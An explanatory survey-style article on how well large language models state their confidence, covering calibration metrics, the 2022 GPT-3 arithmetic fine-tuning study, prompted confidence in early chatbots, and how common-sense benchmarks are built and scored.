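# Stated Uncertainty and Common-Sense Reasoning in Large Language Models: The Evidence and Its Limits

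## What stated confidence and common sense mean, and how each is measured

Large language models are programs trained on very large collections of writing to produce text one small piece at a time. Their wrong answers usually read as fluently as their right ones. Researchers have therefore studied whether a model can also state how likely its answer is to be right, and whether people should rely on that estimate. They have also studied whether models have common sense, which in this field roughly means the ability to answer questions about everyday life that almost any adult finds trivial. Much of the early evidence on both topics came from experiments on OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM between 2020 and 2022.

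### How a language model produces text

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software then picks a token, either the most probable one (greedy decoding) or one at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling), adds it to the text and repeats the computation. The probability of a whole answer s to a question x is the product of the steps:

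P(s | x) = P(s₁ | x) × P(s₂ | x, s₁) × P(s₃ | x, s₁, s₂) × …

A prompt is the text that a user gives the model to continue. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, describes three kinds. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, a one-shot prompt adds one solved example, and a few-shot prompt adds as many examples as fit, typically 10 to 100 for GPT-3, which could take in 2,048 tokens at once. Unlike prompting, fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, by training it further, typically on thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. Brown and colleagues warned that a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of examples may pick up accidental patterns in them and then do badly on other kinds of questions.

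GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model that used all its parameters at every step. PaLM, which Google announced in April 2022, was also trained to predict the next token. It had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens of text. Google also trained versions with 8 and 62 billion parameters to isolate the effect of size. PaLM did much better on tests of multi-step reasoning when its prompts included written-out reasoning steps, a technique called chain of thought. Newer models have since replaced both GPT-3 and PaLM.

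Today's chatbots go through one more kind of training than those models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three steps. The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers. They then had people compare pairs of outputs, and trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which output people would prefer. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score, to train GPT-3 to produce outputs that the reward model rated highly. After such training, a token's probability reflects what raters liked as well as how often people write that token in that context. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a survey of the field, cite evidence that this can make token probabilities a worse guide to accuracy.

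### Three sources of confidence

The most direct way to get a model's confidence is to have the model write it, as a number ("61%") or a word ("medium"). This is called verbalised confidence. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, first obtained well-calibrated statements of this kind, by fine-tuning GPT-3 on arithmetic. Verbalised confidence works with any model that outputs text, and a user with no technical training can read it. But the model produces the "61%" through the same next-token process as the answer. Nothing in that process guarantees that the number tracks accuracy, and only testing can show whether it does.

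Token probability needs no extra output, because the model has already computed it. But it applies to a particular string of words, and the same claim can be worded in many ways. In an example from *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023), a model asked for the capital of France gives probability 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "It's Paris" and 0.1 to "London". The claim that the capital is Paris therefore has probability 0.9, though neither wording of it has more than 0.5. Kuhn and colleagues measure the spread with entropy, −Σ p ln p, which is zero when one outcome has all the probability. Over the three wordings, the entropy is 0.94, the same as if the three answers had named different cities. Grouping the answers by meaning lowers it to 0.33.

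Length also distorts an answer's probability, because each additional token multiplies the total by a number below one. A ten-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.9 has a total probability of about 0.35. To compensate, researchers often divide the logarithm of the probability by the number of tokens, though Kuhn and colleagues note that this has little theoretical justification. Lin and colleagues observe that adding up the probabilities of all the paraphrases is sometimes feasible for a short answer, but a complex claim has a vast number of paraphrases and no clear limit on what counts as one. To avoid this problem, they describe adding "True/false:" after the model's answer and reading off the probability of the token "True". This is still a token probability, but it is the probability of a verdict on the answer rather than of one phrasing of it.

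Sampling agreement measures confidence by putting the same question to the model many times, with random sampling switched on, and taking the share of answers that agree. This is similar to self-consistency, which *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) describes as generating several responses and taking the majority answer. Numbers and option letters are easy to count, but free-text answers must first be grouped by meaning. Kuhn and colleagues use a second, much smaller model for this, and group two answers together if it judges that each implies the other. On 300 answers that the researchers labelled by hand, its judgments were correct 92.7% of the time for one set of questions and 95.5% for another. Kuhn and colleagues then compute the entropy over the groups, which they call semantic entropy. Fewer than 20 samples were often enough.

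Measuring agreement across repeated answers can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time, because the answers still match. It also works poorly for open-ended requests. Yang and colleagues remark that a model that could tell only one joke would be a poor model, not a confident one. They estimate that methods requiring repeated generation add 2 to 20 times the computation of a single answer, or more. Companies that sell access to models often withhold token probabilities, which leaves outsiders with agreement and verbalised confidence. Even so, Yang and colleagues doubt that any advanced method reliably beats a plain entropy score from token probabilities when the prompt contains no examples.

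### Measuring whether confidence is any good

Wherever the confidence comes from, the tests of it are the same. Each answer i has a confidence pᵢ between 0 and 1 and an outcome yᵢ, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Calibration is the match between the two. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define it as perfect when, for every value p,

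P(right | confidence = p) = p

so that of 100 predictions at 0.8, one expects 80 to be right. No finite test can check this at every value. Researchers therefore sort the answers into bins by confidence and compare, within each bin k, the accuracy aₖ with the mean confidence cₖ. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers nₖ in each bin:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / n) × |aₖ − cₖ|

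Overconfidence is simpler. It is mean confidence minus accuracy over the whole test, when that difference is positive:

Overconfidence = (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)

Guo and colleagues found substantial overconfidence in image classifiers. A small five-layer network had an average confidence close to its accuracy, while a 110-layer network was more accurate but had an average confidence far above its accuracy.

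The Brier score averages the squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better:

Brier score = (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A right answer at 50% confidence costs 0.25, and a wrong answer at 90% costs 0.81.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

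AUROC = P(p of right > p of wrong) + ½ P(p of right = p of wrong)

A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means that the confidence is no help.

These measures can disagree sharply about the same answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and attaches one of two confidences to each answer.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
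| 90% | 60 | 48 | 80% | +10 points |
| 60% | 40 | 30 | 75% | −15 points |
| All answers (mean 78%) | 100 | 78 | 78% | 0 |

Overconfidence is zero because the excess in one group cancels the shortfall in the other. ECE adds the sizes of the two gaps, weighted by each group's share of the answers, which gives 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.12. For the Brier score, where lower is better, 48 right answers contribute 0.01 each, 12 wrong ones 0.81, 30 right ones 0.16 and 10 wrong ones 0.36. The total is 18.6, or 0.186 per answer. A model that attached 78% to every answer would score 0.78 × 0.22 = 0.172, so the varied confidences are worse than giving every answer the same one. This is because they barely separate right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC is 0.53, barely above chance, and answers at 90% were right hardly more often than answers at 60%.

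Replacing the stated confidences of 90% and 60% with the observed accuracies of 80% and 75% reduces the ECE to zero. Guo and colleagues describe this method as histogram binning. The Brier score improves to 0.171, slightly better than the constant 78%, but the AUROC doesn't change because each answer stays in its original group. Recalibration can correct the level of a model's confidence, but it adds no information about which answers are wrong.

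For the same reason, a low ECE deserves some suspicion. The constant 78% has an ECE of zero but doesn't help a user judge any particular answer. *Regularising Deep Networks with Deep Generative Models* (2019) similarly warns that random guessing among equally common classes can bring ECE close to zero. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width. With ten bins, the two groups in the example fall into different bins and ECE is 0.12, but with two, both groups fall into the upper bin, their gaps cancel, and ECE is zero. Lin and colleagues instead use bins that hold equal numbers of answers, and weight them equally. Calibration errors from different papers are comparable only if the papers use comparable binning.

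### What counts as common sense

Common sense, unlike calibration, has no exact definition. Do, Li and colleagues (2024) surveyed the literature in *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?* and found that almost none of the papers behind recent datasets named a defining feature of common sense. Older work did somewhat better. Douglas Lenat, who led a long effort to write everyday facts into a database by hand, observed that telling someone such a fact, such as "You have to be awake to eat," would probably confuse or insult them. Other researchers described common sense as the millions of basic facts that most people know and therefore leave out when they write.

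That last feature is a problem for a program that learns from writing. People write what they think is worth saying, so they seldom state the obvious, a tendency researchers call reporting bias. A model's token probabilities reflect what people tend to write, which for everyday facts can be a poor guide to what is true.

Physical common sense concerns objects and what one can do with them. One question in *PIQA* (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2020) is how to make an outdoor pillow. The model must choose between blowing into a tin can and tying it with a rubber band, or doing the same with a trash bag. Social common sense concerns motives, feelings and likely reactions. *Social IQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) includes a question in which Alex has spilled freshly made food on the floor, and the model must choose whether Alex will next want to taste it, mop up or run around in the mess.

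*"Going on a vacation" takes longer than "Going for a walk"* (Zhou, Khashabi and colleagues, 2019) tests temporal common sense, which covers how long events last, how often and when they happen, in what order, and whether a state persists. One item quotes a company chairman on a business deal and asks, "How long did the chairman speak?" Thirty minutes and one hour count as likely answers, and nine hours and twenty seconds as unlikely ones. All these kinds of common sense include knowledge that people leave unsaid, and *CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) is built around such knowledge. One of its questions is "Where would I not want a fox?" The answer is a hen house, and the wrong options include England and the mountains. On these four tests, the best models the researchers tried, all older than GPT-3, scored roughly 18 to 33 percentage points below people.

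Researchers disagree about what counts as common sense. Do and colleagues had three trained annotators sort 100 questions sampled from CommonsenseQA, and they judged that about 27% relied on other knowledge, such as facts people look up or learn at school. In its successor, CommonsenseQA 2.0, the share was about 56%, including a question about whether a male seahorse can give birth. The four models tested, including ChatGPT and Gemini-Pro, scored 4 to 7 points lower on the questions that did need common sense than on the others. An overall score on such a test therefore somewhat overstates a model's common sense.

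### Why the tests are multiple choice

All four tests give the model candidate answers to judge. *A Theoretically Grounded Benchmark for Semantic Evaluation of Machine Common Sense* (Santos, Shen and colleagues, 2022) gives three reasons why this became the standard. Early organised efforts used it and others followed, a computer can mark the answers without human help, and funders wanted it. The Machine Common Sense programme of DARPA, the American defence research agency, relied mainly on multiple choice to track the teams it paid. The format also suits common-sense tests because everyday questions often have no single correct answer. People agree much more readily that nine hours is an implausible length for a chairman's speech than on how long the speech would last. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), in reviewing tests of reasoning, still lists CommonsenseQA, PIQA and HellaSwag, in which a model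 picks the most plausible continuation of a passage.

A model can also pick the right answer from fixed options without doing the intended reasoning. When Sap and colleagues showed their best model only the three answers, without the situation or the question, it still chose correctly 45.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. It could do this because the right answers differed in style from the wrong ones. Santos and colleagues tried to make such shortcuts harder by requiring a separate yes or no for each candidate answer and by sorting questions into nine categories from a theory of common sense, including time, space, goals and emotions.

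With models like GPT-3, the score also depends on how researchers read off the model's choice. They often compare the probabilities of the listed options instead of having the model write an answer, so the wording of each option again affects the result. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a CommonsenseQA item about what a man should use to submerge himself in water. The right option is "whirlpool bath", but much of the probability goes to "bathtub", which expresses the same idea and is not on the list. To correct for this, the paper divides each option's probability after the question by its probability after a bare lead-in such as "the answer is:". This raised the largest GPT-3 model's score on CommonsenseQA from 61.0% to 66.7%. On HellaSwag, the same correction lowered the score from 57.6% to 53.5%, while averaging the log-probability per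 token gave 77.2%, so changing only the calculation moved the score by about 24 points.

According to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), unlisted wordings cannot change the choice if the total probability on all unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the top two options. For example, if those options have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.25 and unlisted strings hold 0.15, the second option would reach only 0.40 even if all the unlisted probability were added to it.

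The answer keys are also a weak point. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025) found ungrammatical text, many typos, misleading prompts and questions with more than one equally correct option in HellaSwag. These faults distort measures of confidence as well as accuracy, because every formula above uses the answer key to determine whether an answer is correct. If 5% of a test's keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly at 100% confidence will appear 95% accurate and overconfident by five percentage points.

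## Training GPT-3 to state its confidence

The earliest confidence ratings from GPT-3 came from prompts alone. In 2020 Gwern Branwen, an independent writer with early access to the model, wrote a prompt that put a bracketed confidence rating before each answer. When one user tried it and asked for half of 102, GPT-3 answered 50.5 with the rating "remote". The low rating was appropriate, since the right answer is 51. The blog post *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* describes how Nick Cammarata of OpenAI got GPT-3 to flag nonsense questions in a similar way. Cammarata's prompt had two examples and a short introduction about a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense. Cammarata had tried few prompts and said the result might be luck.

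Lin and colleagues cite Branwen's prompt as a demonstration that GPT-3 could express uncertainty about simple trivia. But the examples in the prompt were of the same kind as the questions that followed, so it was unclear whether the ratings would still be accurate on different kinds of questions. Lin and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning GPT-3. They released a preprint in May 2022 and revised it in June. In its abstract, they wrote that, to their knowledge, no model had previously expressed calibrated uncertainty about its own answers in natural language. They dropped that sentence from the abstract of the journal version. The figures below come from the June preprint.

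### An arithmetic test

Lin and colleagues built a test called CalibratedMath, which contains 21 arithmetic tasks, such as addition, rounding, finding remainders and naming a prime number below some limit. They split the tasks into sub-tasks by the number of digits and by how the numbers are written (1000 or 1,000). GPT-3 and people find different things hard, so a model can't do well on arithmetic by copying the doubts people express. For example, GPT-3 beat most people on a computer security quiz but did much worse than people on questions like 2 × 3 × 7.

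| Question set | Use | Tasks | Sub-tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add-subtract | Training | 7 | 109 | What is 109 − 3? |
| Multi-answer | Testing | 6 | 16 | Name any prime number smaller than 100 |
| Multiply-divide | Testing | 8 | 71 | What is 25% of 1024? |

The test questions differed from the training questions in both content and difficulty, which created a distribution shift. GPT-3's median accuracy was 21% on Add-subtract, the training set, and 65% on Multi-answer, a test set where many answers count as correct. A model that learned to state low confidence in training therefore had to state higher confidence on Multi-answer, a kind of question it had never seen. Multiply-divide, the other test set, was slightly harder for GPT-3 than the training set.

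All the experiments used the full-sized GPT-3. Smaller models were so bad at arithmetic that they would have been reasonably well calibrated by stating 0% confidence every time.

### Labels for whole groups of questions

Lin and colleagues recorded one GPT-3 answer to each question, using greedy decoding and no examples in the prompt. They kept these answers fixed and trained the model only on the confidence that followed each one.

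The training set had roughly 10,000 examples, made by sampling 100 questions from each Add-subtract sub-task. Each example consisted of a question, GPT-3's answer and a label giving the confidence the model should learn to state. The label was GPT-3's accuracy on the whole sub-task. If GPT-3 got 61 of the 100 questions in a sub-task right, all 100 examples were labeled 61%, including the 39 with wrong answers.

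Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this can produce poor labels. An answer as easy as 10 × 10 = 100 might get a low confidence label because GPT-3 fails most multiplications of two-digit numbers. The labels can also penalise a model for judging single answers well. If GPT-3 answers one of a sub-task's two questions correctly, both labels are 50%. A model that stated 100% for the right answer and 0% for the wrong one would have a perfect Brier score of zero, but training would push both numbers towards 50%, where the Brier score is 0.25. Something similar happened in practice, as the model's fit to the labels kept improving during training while its squared error on individual answers levelled off or rose, so Lin and colleagues stopped training after about 2,700 examples.

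Lin, Hilton and Evans could have avoided the problem by rewarding each stated number according to whether that particular answer was right. They explained in a discussion on the forum LessWrong that this would have required reinforcement learning. Training on labels was easier to do through OpenAI's interface.

### Results on new kinds of questions

Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in two forms, either as a percentage or as one of five labels, each standing for a range of 20 percentage points. They compared these with two measures based on token probabilities. The first was the normalised probability of GPT-3's answer, with no extra training. The second was the probability GPT-3 gave to "True" as a verdict on the answer, after they fine-tuned it on whether each individual answer was right. They also included a constant baseline, which gave every answer the same probability,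 chosen because it scored best on the training questions.

The table shows squared error (the Brier score multiplied by 100) and calibration error in percentage points. Lower is better for both.

| Method | Multi-answer, squared error | Multi-answer, calibration error | Multiply-divide, squared error | Multiply-divide, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant baseline | 34.1 | 31.1 | 15.3 | 8.5 |
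| Verbalised confidence, percentages | 22.0 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 19.0 |
| Verbalised confidence, five labels | 29.0 | 24.0 | 12.7 | 10.6 |
| Probability of the answer | 37.4 | 33.7 | 10.4 | 9.4 |
| Probability of "True" | 33.7 | 38.4 | 11.7 | 7.1 |

The paper's main results table covers only the percentage version. A later table has a row called "verbalized probability" with different figures, which match the five-label version. Lin and colleagues conclude that the two versions perform similarly, but the gap is large enough to matter on Multiply-divide, where the five-label version beat the constant baseline in squared error and the percentage version only matched it.

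On Multi-answer, the stated percentages had a squared error of 22.0, compared with 33.7 to 37.4 for the token probabilities and the baseline. The percentages were still underconfident, but much less so than both token-probability methods. The probability of the answer was probably too low because correct answers split the probability between them, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do. When any number below 100 is correct, GPT-3 can spread its probability over dozens of answers, so a low probability for 37 doesn't imply doubt that 37 is correct.

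Much of the lead over the baseline could have come from a better average level of confidence. If a model gives every answer the same confidence c, and a share a of the answers is right, its Brier score is

a(1 − a) + (c − a)²

and its calibration error is the distance between c and a. Solving for the baseline's figures gives a constant of about 26%, with GPT-3 right on about 58% of Multi-answer questions and 18% of Multiply-divide questions. (These are means, which is why they differ from the medians above.) A constant of 58% would have had a squared error of about 24.4 on Multi-answer, 9.7 points better than the baseline, without separating a single right answer from a wrong one. The percentages improved on the baseline by 12.1 points, which is only a little more.

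Even so, the model did raise its confidence on the easier questions. Its average confidence can't differ from its accuracy by more than the calibration error of 16.4 points, so it must have been at least about 41% on Multi-answer, compared with an average training label of about 26%. This rise is the most impressive part of the result, because no training example asked for a prime number or for two numbers with a given sum.

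The percentages did worse on multiply-divide questions, where they had the highest calibration error of any method, 19.0 against 8.5 for the constant baseline. The untrained probability of the answer had the lowest squared error. Lin and colleagues point out that this set was almost as hard as the training set, so a constant was bound to do well. A reader on LessWrong had expected the opposite pattern, since a model could have guessed its chances on multiplication from the number of digits. The percentages did carry some information. Their calibration error of 19 points accounts for at least 3.6 points of squared error (0.19² = 0.036), so they could not have matched the constant's squared error without separating right answers from wrong ones to some degree. The stated levels were wrong, but recalibration could have corrected them, given a sample of marked answers to multiply-divide questions.

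Lin and colleagues also swapped the sets and trained on Multiply-divide. Calibration error on Add-subtract was then 9.9 points for the percentages and 6.8 for the five labels, and on Multi-answer it was 40.7 and 30.2. GPT-3 fails so many Multiply-divide questions that this training set had hardly any confidences above 50%, though most Multi-answer tasks called for them. The fine-tuned model also seemed able to state a percentage only if that exact number had appeared in training. Lin and colleagues describe the swapped experiment as reasonable generalisation. The five labels did have the best scores on Multi-answer, but an error of 30 or 40 points is hard to call reasonable calibration. The success in the main experiment evidently depended on a training set with enough high confidences.

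### Fifty examples in a prompt

Lin and colleagues also tried few-shot prompting, with 1 to 50 solved examples from the Add-subtract set and no fine-tuning. They drew new examples for every test question because, with a fixed set, GPT-3 tended to copy the confidence from the last example. With only a few examples, its confidence was uncalibrated. Calibration began to improve at 25 examples, and at 50 it was nearly as good as the fine-tuned model's on both test sets.

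The comparison somewhat favours the prompted model. For the fine-tuned model, the researchers used the confidence that GPT-3 wrote. For the prompted model, they averaged its five most probable confidence tokens, weighted by their probabilities. If GPT-3 gave equal probability to 70% and 50%, for example, the average would be 60%. Averaging makes the most difference when a model has seen few examples. Someone who reads only the model's output can't calculate this average.

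Fifty examples cover fewer than half of the 109 training sub-tasks. Lin and colleagues argue that so few examples could hardly have taught GPT-3 what makes arithmetic difficult. They think it more likely that the model already had information related to its chances of being right and learned from the examples how to use it.

### What GPT-3 might have learned instead

Lin and colleagues tested two simpler explanations for the results. GPT-3 might have learned to write out its token probabilities, or it might have learned crude cues to difficulty, such as the size of the numbers. In slides for a talk about the paper, they answer "No" to the first and "Not for heuristics we tested" to the second.

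Their best evidence against copying is the Multi-answer result. The probability of the model's answer was underconfident there, and a model that only reported it would have been just as underconfident, but the stated percentages did far better. They also compared squared errors across the Multiply-divide sub-tasks and found that the errors of the verbalised confidence correlated only moderately with those of the answer's probability. This test is weaker because it compares errors rather than the confidences themselves. A model that copied the answer's probability and added 20 points would make different errors even though it used no other information.

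To test whether crude cues could explain GPT-3's stated confidence, the researchers trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on the same labels. It used only the number of digits, the operation and the way the numbers were written. Its squared error was 29.7 on Multi-answer and 17.7 on Multiply-divide, compared with 29.0 and 12.7 for the five-label version of verbalised confidence. GPT-3 was therefore clearly better than the regression on Multiply-divide but only barely better on Multi-answer. The percentage version clearly beat the regression on Multi-answer, but its calibration error on Multiply-divide was slightly worse (19.0 against 18.5).

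The regression also couldn't learn that multiplication is hard, because no training question involved it. GPT-3's pretraining text included a great deal about arithmetic, and the model could have learned from it which operations people find difficult. GPT-3 could therefore have beaten the regression by making a better-informed guess about difficulty.

Lin and colleagues then looked for signs that the useful information was in GPT-3 before fine-tuning. They used a GPT-3 model to turn each question and its answer together into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. They then trained a linear probe, a classifier that uses a weighted sum of those numbers, to predict whether the answer was right. The probe's squared error was 14.0 on Multiply-divide, better than the regression's 17.7, and 31.2 on Multi-answer, slightly worse than the regression.

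The probe therefore found useful information on one test set and little on the other. The embeddings came from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to judge similarity of meaning, though Lin and colleagues expect that the original model would give similar results. A probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it when it states a confidence. Lin and colleagues call this evidence tentative, and in the slides they answer "Maybe" to the question of whether the fine-tuned model draws on features of the original GPT-3.

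### Names in place of "low" and "high"

The five labels were originally "lowest", "low", "medium", "high" and "highest". Lin and colleagues found that the names "john", "sam", "matt", "dan" and "tom" worked very slightly better, and used those throughout. They give no reason. GPT-3 may have already learned from ordinary writing when people call something "low" or "high", and training would have had to override those habits. It would have had less to override with a name like "sam", which has no usual connection with confidence.

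The difference was so small that it may not need an explanation, but it affects how to interpret the results for confidence in words. A user would need a key to know that one name stands for 30% and another for 70%. The experiment shows that GPT-3 could learn to sort its answers into five groups with arbitrary names. It provides little evidence about whether the model understood what "low confidence" means, or whether its ordinary use of such words indicated how accurate its answers were.

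### Whether the confidence was GPT-3's own

Lin and colleagues take the results as evidence that GPT-3 learned to express uncertainty it already had, which they connect with honesty. They call a model honest if it can put into words everything it represents internally and doesn't misrepresent any of it. A model could be calibrated without being honest in this sense, for instance by imitating a well-calibrated person, but they think this is unlikely for a model that is well calibrated on diverse questions.

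The experiment makes it implausible that GPT-3 was imitating people. The labels followed GPT-3's own pattern of failures, which differs from the human pattern, and the model applied some of what it learned to new questions.

But the labels came from outside the model. The researchers measured how often GPT-3 failed on each sub-task and then trained it to repeat that figure. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), published two months later, warns that a model given its own, similar training could be learning "how hard is this question in general?" rather than whether it knows the answer, and the same concern applies here. Such a model might be well calibrated across many kinds of questions but unable to tell which of its answers to a given kind were wrong.

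Two further experiments would help to tell these apart. The first would check whether GPT-3 was more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones within a single sub-task, where every question has the same label. The paper's main scores pool the sub-tasks, and its plot of squared errors for separate Multiply-divide sub-tasks doesn't compare confidence in right and wrong answers. The second would replace GPT-3's answer with an obviously wrong one and check whether the stated confidence fell. Without such tests, the safest reading is that GPT-3 learned roughly how often it succeeds at different kinds of arithmetic, and could partly extend this to kinds it hadn't trained on. That is a real achievement for a model whose confidence was poorly calibrated before training, but it doesn't show that the model was reporting doubt about the particular answer it had just given. Later researchers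 have looked inside models for a signal of such doubt.

### Beyond arithmetic

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment was narrow. They tested one model on one subject, and the questions changed a good deal in difficulty between training and testing but not in content or format. They suggested trying history and biology, conversation, long answers and forecasting, as well as other models and reinforcement learning. When someone on LessWrong raised forecasting, they guessed that training on simple arithmetic wouldn't help a model with questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site.

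Verbalised confidence did best on a test with much easier questions than the training set, where the danger was underconfidence. People who rely on a model usually have more to fear when the questions get harder and its confidence stays high. Multiply-divide was the only shift to harder questions in the main experiment. GPT-3's accuracy fell by just 8.5 points there, and verbalised confidence had its worst calibration error relative to the other methods. The paper therefore gives little reason to expect that confidence learned on easy questions will fall far enough on hard ones.

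Other researchers have since taken the same basic approach beyond arithmetic. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024), in *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*, fine-tuned models on their own predictions with expressions of uncertainty added, so that the models would state calibrated uncertainty in words instead of numbers. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, trained models to hedge according to how much their repeated answers to a question vary. The hedge therefore depends on the individual question, unlike the 2022 labels, which were set by sub-task. It also reflects the model's consistency rather than its accuracy, so a model that repeats the same mistake every time would learn to state it without a hedge.

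## Asking models how sure they are

Fine-tuning GPT-3 to state its confidence required about 10,000 marked answers and access to OpenAI's training service. Asking for confidence in the prompt takes almost no effort, and it also works on models that outsiders can't train. Two papers tested this approach on the first popular chatbots. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the main alternative. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) found that stated confidence was far too high and barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Both findings can be true, because stated confidence can be better calibrated than the alternative and still be poorly calibrated.

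### Six ways to ask

The simplest prompt requests an answer and a number together. Researchers have tried several variations on it.

| Request | Sample wording | Where the confidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A percentage or probability | Give an answer with "the probability that it is correct (0.0 to 1.0)" | The stated number |
| A word scale | "describe how likely it is that your guess is correct", with a list from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance" | A number assigned to each phrase |
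| A probability for every option | Give "the likelihood that each option is correct", adding up to 1 | The number for the chosen option |
| Several guesses | "Provide your K best guesses and the probability that each is correct" | The number for the likeliest guess |
| Reasoning first | "analyze step by step, provide your answer and your confidence in this answer" | The number after the reasoning |
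| A separate turn | "How likely is the above answer to be correct?" | The number in the second reply |

Psychologists have found that people become less overconfident if they consider alternatives before they answer, so Tian and colleagues had models list two or four guesses. They also assigned a number to each phrase on the word scale in two ways. The first used a survey of 123 people, and the second used the model's actual accuracy when it chose that phrase on a separate set of questions. The second method is a form of recalibration, so it requires answers marked right or wrong.

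A "separate turn" can mean two things. Tian and colleagues asked for the rating in the next message of the same conversation, where the answer still appeared as the model's own. Xiong and colleagues opened a new chat and showed the model the question with a "possible answer", reasoning that people find others' mistakes more easily than their own. They also had models rate each step of their reasoning, then multiplied the ratings. Five steps at 90% each give 0.9⁵, or 59%, so a long chain of reasoning gets a low combined rating even if the model is fairly sure of each step.

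### Results from the first chatbots

Tian and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two versions of Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama 2. They used 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ and all 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. The models answered in their own words, and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 judged whether each answer matched the answer key. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for GPT-3.5, where lower is better.

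| Source of confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling agreement, ten answers | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| One guess with a probability | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Four guesses with probabilities | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| One guess, probability in a second turn | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
| Reasoning and one guess, probability in a second turn | 0.110 | 0.323 | 0.419 |
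| Word scale, values from the survey | 0.062 | 0.166 | 0.306 |
| Word scale, values from actual accuracy | 0.058 | 0.064 | 0.125 |

Their description leaves it unclear whether they squared the gaps between confidence and accuracy, so these figures are best compared only with each other.

Giving a single confidence number with the answer did better than sampling agreement on all three datasets, and listing four guesses cut the error on SciQ by almost three quarters. Having the model reason first lowered the error by only 0.01 to 0.02 compared with the other method that asked for a rating in a second turn.

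GPT-4 showed the same advantage for stated probabilities, but Claude 1 didn't. When Claude 1 gave one guess, its stated probability was worse calibrated than sampling agreement on SciQ and TruthfulQA. Tian and colleagues also set aside the least confident answers in stages and measured the accuracy of the rest. On TriviaQA and SciQ, sampling agreement scored better on this measure for both Claude 1 and Llama 2. Some of that lead may come from better answers, since the most common of ten answers is often more accurate than a single guess, and more accurate answers also raise the score.

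Xiong and colleagues used more demanding questions, including arithmetic, professional law, business ethics and two sets that they class as common sense. With a plain prompt, most confidences fell between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. Across eight sets, the average ECE fell from 0.52 for GPT-3 to 0.18 for GPT-4. Discrimination improved much less, with the average AUROC rising from 0.51 to 0.63 (0.5 is chance). GPT-4 scored only 0.55 and 0.60 on the common-sense sets, one of which has questions like "Did Aristotle use a laptop?"

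Some prompts lowered the ECE, but none was best in every case. GPT-4 improved most consistently when it rated its answer in a new chat, while GPT-3.5 did best when it gave several guesses. A lower ECE also didn't always make it easier to find wrong answers. When GPT-4 reasoned first on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it got 93.6% right and stated 100% confidence every time. Its ECE was a respectable 0.064, but its confidence was the same for right and wrong answers.

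Agreement among repeated answers was more informative than the model's stated confidence. When Xiong and colleagues sampled five answers from GPT-3.5 and used their agreement as the confidence measure, average AUROC across five datasets rose from 0.56 to 0.73. It rose from 0.55 to 0.93 on GSM8K but reached only 0.66 on law questions.

They then tried combining repetition with stated confidence. One method weights each answer by its stated confidence. If a model answers A at 90%, A at 80% and B at 70%, the confidence in A is (90 + 80) / (90 + 80 + 70), or 71%. Another method, Pair-Rank, has the model list several guesses each time and uses only their order. It looks for a set of probabilities P under which answer u comes ahead of answer v with probability

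P(u) / (P(u) + P(v))

and chooses the set that best fits the observed orders. For GPT-4, Pair-Rank brought the mean ECE down to 0.069, compared with 0.120 for plain agreement, but the AUROC hardly changed (0.676 against 0.669).

### Hard questions and easy questions

The gap between confidence and accuracy varies with difficulty, which a single average doesn't show. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) studied this variation in five reasoning models and six ordinary chat models. They preregistered the study, committing to a set of analyses in advance. On most of the multiple-choice sets, the models reasoned briefly and then gave a probability for every option.

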